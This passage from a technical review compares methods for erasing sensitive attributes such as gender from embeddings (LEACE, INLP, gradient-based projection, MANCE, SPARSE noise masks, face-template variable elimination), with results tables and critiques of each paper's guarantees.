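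In this example, both results reveal n and nothing else, so they carry the same information. More generally, any two projections that remove the same single direction leave the same amount of information for an unrestricted attacker. LEACE's advantage is that it keeps the vectors closer to the originals, which matters when they go into an already trained classifier or back into the network.

Belrose and colleagues tested this on biographies encoded by a frozen BERT. After LEACE, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but also raised the difference to 0.158. The new classifier used gender-related differences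 within professions, which can remain even when the overall averages for men and women are equal.

The number of directions to remove grows with the number of categories. For 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict parts of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

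LEACE also works inside a network, as weight masks do. Because editing one layer changes what later layers receive, Belrose and colleagues fitted it to each layer in turn. Erasing part-of-speech information throughout the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The increase therefore came from losing part-of-speech information rather than from editing the vectors.

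The guarantee covers only linear predictors on the fitting data, and nonlinear probes trained by He and colleagues easily recovered the attribute. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any general method can stop all nonlinear attackers without destroying the vectors, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. They point out that, in the worst case, a vector could hold the attribute in encrypted form.

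### Projections aimed at nonlinear probes

A less ambitious aim is to defeat the nonlinear classifiers that an attacker is likely to train. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, extend the iterative approach from linear classifiers to neural ones. They train a small network f to predict the attribute, with a positive score for one group, a negative score for the other and zero for undecided. Then they move every vector to the point where the network is undecided:

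x′ = x − f(x) × ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction that raises the score fastest. If the score is 6 and the gradient is (3, 0), the formula subtracts 6 × (3, 0)/9 = (2, 0), which lowers the score by 3 × 2 = 6. The step is exact if the network is linear between the original point and the moved one. The formula can be applied to a new vector without knowing its label. After each round, the method trains a new network on the moved vectors, because other boundaries may still separate the groups. If f is linear, the method reduces to INLP.

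Both frozen and fine-tuned encoders were tested on the biographies, and these results, in per cent, are for the frozen ones. Leakage is the accuracy of a new probe with two hidden layers of 512 units. RLACE is a linear method that finds the direction to remove by training adversarially against a linear classifier.

| Method | BERT, profession | BERT, gender leakage | RoBERTa, profession | RoBERTa, gender leakage |
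|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 79.9 | 99.3 | 79.1 | 97.3 |
| INLP | 75.7 | 95.8 | 76.8 | 81.3 |
| RLACE | 79.8 | 98.6 | 78.6 | 90.9 |
| Gradient-based projection | 78.8 | 69.7 | 77.5 | 65.7 |

The linear methods hardly protected BERT's vectors. The gradient-based method removed most of the gender signal and lowered profession accuracy by about one point, but gender could still be predicted with 69.7% accuracy, well above the roughly 54% from always answering "male". On tweets encoded by DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis, it lowered dialect leakage from 75.7% to 56.5% and sentiment accuracy by one point. Iskander and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer for removal and two for testing. Because these designs are similar, a different kind of classifier might recover more.

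Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, suggest that such methods waste part of each step. Real vectors lie only in a thin, curved region of the space, called a manifold, and a step that leaves this region may damage unrelated attributes. Their July 2026 method therefore takes each vector's nearest unedited neighbours, finds the main directions in which they vary, and keeps only the part of the classifier's gradient that lies along those directions. It also limits each step to a fraction of the distance to the neighbours. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then a projection that reduces differences between the groups' covariances.

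The text experiments combined 13 language models with three attributes to erase, making 39 settings. Each setting had a control attribute that the eraser should preserve, such as profession when the target was gender. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate a new nonlinear probe was than a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, when control accuracy could fall by at most 1 or 3 points. "At chance" counts the settings where the probe was within half a point of that baseline, out of those where the method stayed within the limit on lost control accuracy.

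| Method | Excess, limit 1 | At chance | Excess, limit 3 | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| Gradient-based projection | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator (Akbari and colleagues) | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

A variant that took steps of similar size without the restriction left 5.7 points at the stricter limit and 9.8 at the looser one, and stayed within the limits in far fewer settings. This suggests that the restriction itself helps. Gender was the hardest of the three attributes to remove because it is closely tied to profession. MANCE++ reached chance on gender for 3 of 13 models when profession accuracy could fall by 1 point, and for 12 when it could fall by 5.

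These are the best leakage figures for frozen text representations among the projection methods, but an excess of 0.0 doesn't prove that the information was removed. For methods that work in steps, Avitan and colleagues picked the step whose probe score on the test data was closest to chance, so a score that was low by luck would favour the method. LEACE has only one step, so it doesn't benefit from this selection. The probe was also fairly small, with 128 hidden units per layer, and a larger one might recover more information. The method also takes more computation than a mask or LEACE. Fitting it took about eight minutes on a current graphics processor, compared with seconds for LEACE.

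### Separating the attributes before erasing one

Projection has trouble when the target and the sensitive attribute share directions, because removing one damages the other. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, an October 2026 study, deal with this by separating the two first. They measure how well a representation encodes an attribute by how much a fitted probe lowers the prediction loss compared with the best constant guess. Interference is then the share of this score that the target loses when LEACE erases the sensitive attribute:

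interference = 1 − (target score after erasure / target score before)

If the score falls from 0.4 to 0.1, interference is 0.75. The method first trains a transformation of the frozen vectors that lowers interference while preserving the target, then applies an ordinary eraser. "Topological" refers to how the method summarises the scores and interactions when there are many attributes.

They used vectors from a frozen ResNet-50 for photographs and a frozen BERT for text, reduced to 128 dimensions. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, in per cent, for erasers that brought linear leakage below 10% on a scale adjusted for chance:

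| Data | Untreated | LEACE | Separation, then LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, hiding the background | 56.5 | 13.7 | 74.5 |
| Biographies | 78.8 | 59.5 | 81.6 |
| Tweets that mention a user | 39.2 | 50.5 | 58.0 |
| Online comments | 53.3 | 52.6 | 60.6 |

The projection in the first row fails badly because water birds in that dataset mostly appear against water and land birds against land. Equalising the averages of the two backgrounds therefore also removes much of what distinguishes the birds. Separation avoided most of this damage. It raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.9 points across seven erasers and all four datasets.

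The comparison measures leakage only with linear probes, so it shows that separation makes erasure easier, but not that it stops nonlinear probes from recovering the sensitive attribute. It also suggests a use for the paired masks that Zhang and colleagues designed for separation. A data holder could apply a mask first and then fit a projection to the masked vectors, though Pont and Garth did not try this.

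### When a mask is still the better choice

Masks can remove information that a linear projection leaves in place, because dropping a unit from the final vector removes everything that unit held, in both linear and nonlinear form. In the earlier example where the attribute is the product of two units, deleting either unit removes the attribute, but LEACE changes nothing because the groups' averages are already equal. If tests show that an attribute is concentrated in a few units, and the target can be predicted without them, deleting those units is simpler and safer than erasing a direction.

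Weight masks can make the target easier to predict, as they did for sentiment in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, whereas a projection of the final vector can only remove information. But weight masks require the encoder and the original texts. Someone who has only stored vectors has to choose between unit masks and projections, and a projection is the better starting point for an attribute spread over many units.

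None of these studies tests unit masks and projections for leakage with the same probe, so how much better one works than the other remains unmeasured. *RAVEL* and Mueller and colleagues include both methods but measure the model's answers instead of leakage. Iskander, Avitan, Pont and their co-authors measure leakage but don't include unit masks. The 59.8% dialect leakage of Zhang and colleagues' weight masks can't be fairly compared with the 56.5% of gradient-based projection, because the encoders, tweets and probes all differed. A fair test would apply each method to the same frozen vectors, tune each to the same target accuracy, and train the same new linear and nonlinear probes on every result, including vectors that had been masked and then projected.

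## Using a mask to decide where to add noise

Masks and projections apply a fixed calculation to every vector, and an attacker can train on the results. Unlike them, random noise limits what any attacker can infer, however much training data the attacker has. But adding enough noise to every unit to hide one attribute also obscures the other information in the vector. A mask could reduce this damage by marking the units that need the noise most.

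Organisations often share vectors with others. A company that wants a language model to answer questions from its documents may store a vector for each passage in an outside database, which finds the passages closest to a question. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) reconstructs the original text from the vector alone. An earlier attack, Vec2Text, could recover up to 92% of a short passage. An attacker who can run the same encoder and the same protection on other texts can produce as many training examples as needed.

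### Finding the sensitive units

Tsai and colleagues designed their method, SPARSE, for this situation. The data owner first lists the words to protect, such as names or diseases. The owner then trains a mask of hard concrete gates, described earlier, with a classifier that distinguishes sentences containing these words from copies without them. Before releasing a vector, the owner adds noise to it, adding more to units where the mask is high.

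A mask value near 1 therefore marks a unit as sensitive, whereas in the toxicity example it marked a unit to keep.

The formula for the sparsity penalty contains a puzzling sign. As printed, the loss is

loss = classification loss − λ × (average probability that a gate is open)

Training minimises this loss, so the minus sign pushes the gates open. Raising the average probability from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, would lower the loss by 0.6λ. If all gates were fully open, every unit would get the same amount of noise and the mask would have no effect. The minus is probably a misprint for a plus, because the stated aim is a sparse mask and the reported results differ from those of uniform noise. A reimplementation would need the plus sign to encourage sparsity.

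### The noise and its guarantee

Let mᵢ be the mask value of unit i, rescaled so that the average over all n units is 1, and let vᵢ = mᵢ + 0.000001. SPARSE releases x + z, where x is the original vector and the noise z has the density

p(z) ∝ exp(−ε‖z‖ᴍ), with ‖z‖ᴍ = √(Σᵢ zᵢ²/vᵢ)

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more noise. To draw z, the owner picks a random direction u of length 1 and a random number r from a gamma distribution with shape n and scale 1/ε, then sets zᵢ = √vᵢ × r × uᵢ. The variance of the noise in a unit is proportional to vᵢ. If half the gates are fully open and half are closed, the open units get about 1.4 times as much noise as they would with uniform noise, and the closed ones get a thousandth as much. If every vᵢ is 1, the noise is uniform and the method is the generalised Laplace mechanism, which Tsai and colleagues compare with SPARSE.

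The guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much more likely any output can be under one input than under another. For any two vectors x and x′ and any set O of possible outputs,

P(x + z is in O) ≤ exp(ε‖x − x′‖ᴍ) × P(x′ + z is in O)

For a given output y, the ratio of its densities under x and x′ is exp(ε(‖y − x′‖ᴍ − ‖y − x‖ᴍ)), which by the triangle inequality is at most exp(ε‖x − x′‖ᴍ). If ε‖x − x′‖ᴍ is 0.1, no output is more than about 1.1 times as likely under one vector as under the other. Retraining a classifier cannot get around this limit, because the classifier receives only the noisy output. However, the limit applies to a single release, and someone who receives several noisy copies of the same vector can average out much of the noise.

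The proof holds for any positive values of vᵢ, even random ones. The guarantee therefore comes entirely from the noise, and the mask only determines how the formula measures distance. A difference of d in unit i counts as d/√vᵢ, so differences count for less in heavily noised units and more in the others.

### Units that get almost no noise

Tsai and colleagues relate this stretched distance to the ordinary one, ‖x − x′‖:

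‖x − x′‖/√n ≤ ‖x − x′‖ᴍ ≤ ‖x − x′‖/√c

where c is the smallest of the vᵢ. They conclude that SPARSE gives a guarantee comparable to that of uniform noise with the same budget. But a hard concrete gate can close completely, which makes c equal to 0.000001 and 1/√c equal to 1,000. Suppose two vectors differ by 0.01 in one unit with a closed gate, and ε is 10. Under uniform noise the exponent is 0.1. Under SPARSE it is 100, and a factor of e¹⁰⁰ is no protection at all. To match the uniform guarantee in ordinary distance, SPARSE would need a budget of 0.01, which means 1,000 times as much noise.

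Deleting a disease from a sentence may slightly change many units, including some with closed gates. The formula gives strong protection only if nearly all of the change falls in the noised units. Training doesn't ensure this, because the sparsity penalty can leave out units that duplicate information in the others.

The budget is also hard to interpret without knowing the vectors' scale. With 768 units and ε = 10, uniform noise has an average length of about 77 and typically shifts each unit by about 2.8. In a preliminary analysis by Tsai and colleagues, the largest difference between sentences with and without sensitive words averaged 0.04 in the most sensitive units. At that scale, the noise would obscure the information in the vectors, yet they remained useful in the main experiments at this budget. Those experiments presumably used a different scale, but the paper doesn't give it, so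 we can't convert ε = 10 into a concrete limit on what an attacker learns.

Asghar, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) found another oddity in this kind of Laplace noise, which is that applying it to a text word by word returns either the original word or a completely unrelated one, and very rarely a word with a similar meaning. A guarantee that depends on distance is strongest for close neighbours, so its practical value depends on how close neighbouring vectors are in a given set.

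### What the attackers recovered

In these experiments, leakage is the share of sensitive words in the original sentences that also appear in the attacker's reconstructions. Tsai and colleagues retrained the attackers for each defence. They fine-tuned Vec2Text, their main attacker, for 50 passes over vectors protected by the method being tested, so it had already trained on noisy vectors when they measured leakage.

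The table shows results for a budget of 10 on six datasets. Utility is the correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity for the three datasets whose names begin with STS, and a measure of search quality for the others. All figures are multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Leakage, no noise | Leakage, uniform | Leakage, SPARSE | Utility, no noise | Utility, uniform | Utility, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
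| STS12 | 60.09 | 22.34 | 19.31 | 74.25 | 60.72 | 65.27 |
| STS14 | 21.97 | 4.04 | 2.41 | 79.25 | 70.28 | 74.44 |
| STSB | 86.75 | 53.79 | 32.39 | 80.64 | 71.87 | 76.14 |
| FIQA | 77.35 | 35.17 | 31.62 | 33.56 | 21.74 | 23.45 |
| Quora | 89.30 | 57.44 | 33.67 | 84.01 | 70.04 | 82.19 |
| NFCorpus | 88.18 | 29.73 | 12.16 | 31.63 | 27.31 | 29.61 |

SPARSE did better than uniform noise on both leakage and utility every time, but most of the protection came from the noise. On STS12, uniform noise lowered leakage by 37.75 points and the mask lowered it by another 3.03, so the noise accounts for 93% of the total. On Quora, where the mask helped most, the noise still accounts for 57%. The mask did more for utility, recovering a third of the utility lost to uniform noise on STS12 and 87% on Quora.

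The advantage shrinks as the noise gets weaker. At a budget of 30, leakage on STS12 was 43.81% with SPARSE and 44.74% with uniform noise. On STS14, SPARSE leaked more than uniform noise at all three larger budgets tested, for example 14.70% against 11.22% at a budget of 30.

On clinical notes, again with a budget of 10, leakage of words for the patient's sex fell from 88.40% to 43.38% with uniform noise and to 28.45% with SPARSE. The mask therefore accounted for a quarter of SPARSE's reduction. This was the mask's best result on these notes, and for words about age it lowered leakage only from 31.88% to 28.98%.

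The figure of 28.45% is the share of cases in which the exact word turned up, so it does not mean that an attacker would guess a patient's sex less often than a coin toss. A reconstruction with "he" in place of "male" would count as protected. In one of the paper's examples, the word to protect is "coronary", and the original sentence describes a man with coronary disease and an earlier heart attack. The reconstruction from the SPARSE vector describes a man with a heart attack and congestive heart disease. This counts as a success, although it still reveals that the patient has a serious heart condition.

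Nobody trained a probe to predict sex or illness as a label. The nearest equivalent is a small network that predicts which words a sentence contains, without reconstructing the sentence. On STS12 it recovered 29.59% of the sensitive words from SPARSE vectors, compared with 19.31% for Vec2Text, although Vec2Text had done better on unprotected vectors. Noise seems to disrupt the more elaborate attack more than the simple one, so an auditor should report the higher figure.

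An attacker can also try to estimate the noise. *BeamClean* (Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues, 2025) combined such estimates with a language model's predictions of which words are likely to follow each other. This always recovered more text from vectors with Laplace or Gaussian noise than looking for the nearest word did. The paper attacked the word vectors that enter a language model, not sentence vectors, and did not test SPARSE.

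### How much depends on the mask

If the mask marks the right units, protection should be strongest for the chosen words. Tsai and colleagues checked this by training masks for small groups of words. With a mask for days of the week, leakage fell by 76.2% for the target words, 46.2% for words with similar meanings, and 11.7% for unrelated words. Results for months, cities and gender words were similar. The mask directs the noise towards a topic, so sensitive information the owner forgot to list gets little protection.

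They also tried a version that set each unit's noise by how strongly it influences the attacker's predictions. On STS12, this lowered leakage to 12.01% and raised utility to 67.45. The learned mask therefore achieved only about 30% of the possible improvement in leakage over uniform noise, so it probably misses some units that the attacker uses.

The results are sensitive to λ, the weight of the sparsity penalty. These figures are again for a budget of 10:

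| λ | STS12, leakage | STS12, utility | FIQA, leakage | FIQA, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 36.87 | 1.28 | 13.82 |
| 0.005 | 3.82 | 48.05 | 6.42 | 18.67 |
| 0.001 (default) | 19.31 | 65.27 | 31.62 | 23.45 |
| 0.0005 | 25.83 | 59.78 | 36.43 | 21.42 |
| 0.0001 | 33.02 | 52.45 | 40.82 | 18.63 |
| Uniform noise | 22.34 | 60.72 | 35.17 | 21.74 |

Only the default λ beats uniform noise on both leakage and utility. The two smaller values do worse on both, which is strange because a weaker penalty should leave more gates open and so bring the noise closer to uniform. The larger values look better against stronger uniform noise. On STS12, uniform noise with a budget of 5 left 7.36% leakage and a utility of 29.28, and SPARSE with a λ of 0.005 and a budget of 10 was better on both. The mask can clearly help, but a data holder would have to tune λ on separate data. The experiments also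 don't include random masks, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right units.

An owner who still has the text can change it before encoding. Replacing each sensitive word with another of the same category gave a utility of 64.46 on STS12, almost the same as SPARSE. Tsai and colleagues assume that replacement leaks nothing, whereas SPARSE leaked 19.31%. Their assumption is optimistic because the rest of the sentence may reveal the original word. On FIQA, replacement did worse, with a utility of 18.37 compared with 23.45 for SPARSE. SPARSE is most attractive when replacing words would reduce utility too much, or when the owner has only the stored vectors and a previously trained mask.

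### Dropping variables from face templates

Face recognition researchers had already tried choosing sensitive units and deleting them. A face recognition system stores a vector for each person, called a template, and compares it with the vector of a new photograph. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) examined 113 attributes, including age, hairstyle and glasses, and could predict 74 of them from templates with over 90% accuracy. In some cases, they reached this accuracy only for the half of the predictions in which their classifier was most confident.

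Terhörst, Damer and colleagues (2019), in *Suppressing Gender and Age in Face Templates Using Incremental Variable Elimination*, trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict gender or age from face templates. They deleted the variables that contributed most to the predictions, then repeated the process with new trees trained on the remaining variables. This produces a binary mask on the final vector, learned without gradients. Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021), in *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, list the method's best results. Gender prediction accuracy fell from 94.8% to 77.9% and age prediction accuracy from 68.7% to 50.6%, while the recognition error rose from 3.1% to 3.8%.

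The method did much worse on newer templates. In *Multi-IVE*, Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2023) extended it to sex, age and ethnicity together and retrained their classifiers as they deleted more variables. On templates from ArcFace, a widely used face encoder, deleting the chosen variables worked no better than deleting variables at random. With about 400 of the 512 variables deleted, a classifier could still predict sex with about 85% accuracy, and recognition was considerably worse.

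Deletion worked better on the templates' principal components, which are weighted combinations of the original variables. This fits the earlier evidence that directions often separate attributes better than units do. But applying the method as far as possible raised the recognition error to 34.5%. Keeping the five largest components gave an error of 13.6%, and average accuracy for the three attributes was 48.7%, still above the 39% expected from guessing.

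Noise can also seem to protect faces more than it does. An earlier method added noise to templates and gave each one a random length, which confused some classifiers. Terhörst, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Enhancement of Soft-biometric Privacy with Negative Face Recognition*, retested it with attackers who rescaled all templates to the same length before training. A nearest-neighbour classifier still predicted gender correctly about 96% of the time, compared with 97.3% without noise.

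### An attack based on similarity

The attack by Osorio-Roig and colleagues works because a protected template must still be usable for recognition, so similar templates have to stay similar after protection. People with similar templates also tend to be of the same gender. The attacker therefore compares a protected template with those of people whose gender is known and infers the gender from the closest matches.

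They tested the attack on two methods that hide gender. PFRNet trains a network to separate gender from identity, and PE-MIU cuts each template into blocks and shuffles them. The attack guessed gender correctly about 80% of the time for PFRNet and 89% for PE-MIU, averaged over several combinations of datasets. Against PE-MIU, it beat the best ordinary classifier by at least 16 percentage points in every combination. The evidence is less clear for PFRNet, where a classifier trained on one of the datasets reached 86.0% accuracy and the attack only 72.9%. The ordinary classifiers used basic settings, so better-tuned ones might have narrowed the gap.

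Osorio-Roig and colleagues tested their attack only on gender and did not try it against variable elimination. Their argument suggests that any template that remains good for recognition may be vulnerable, but it is unknown how well the attack would work on templates with deleted variables. SPARSE vectors also have to preserve similarity for search, and nobody appears to have tried a comparable attack on them.

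Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2025), in *Cancelable Face Biometrics With Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement*, instead scrambled templates with a separate secret key for each person. Classifiers could then predict sex and ethnicity no better than guessing. When the researchers simulated a stolen key, accuracy for sex rose to between 70% and 87%, depending on the scrambling method. Deleting components before scrambling lowered these figures, but the more they deleted, the less accurate recognition became.
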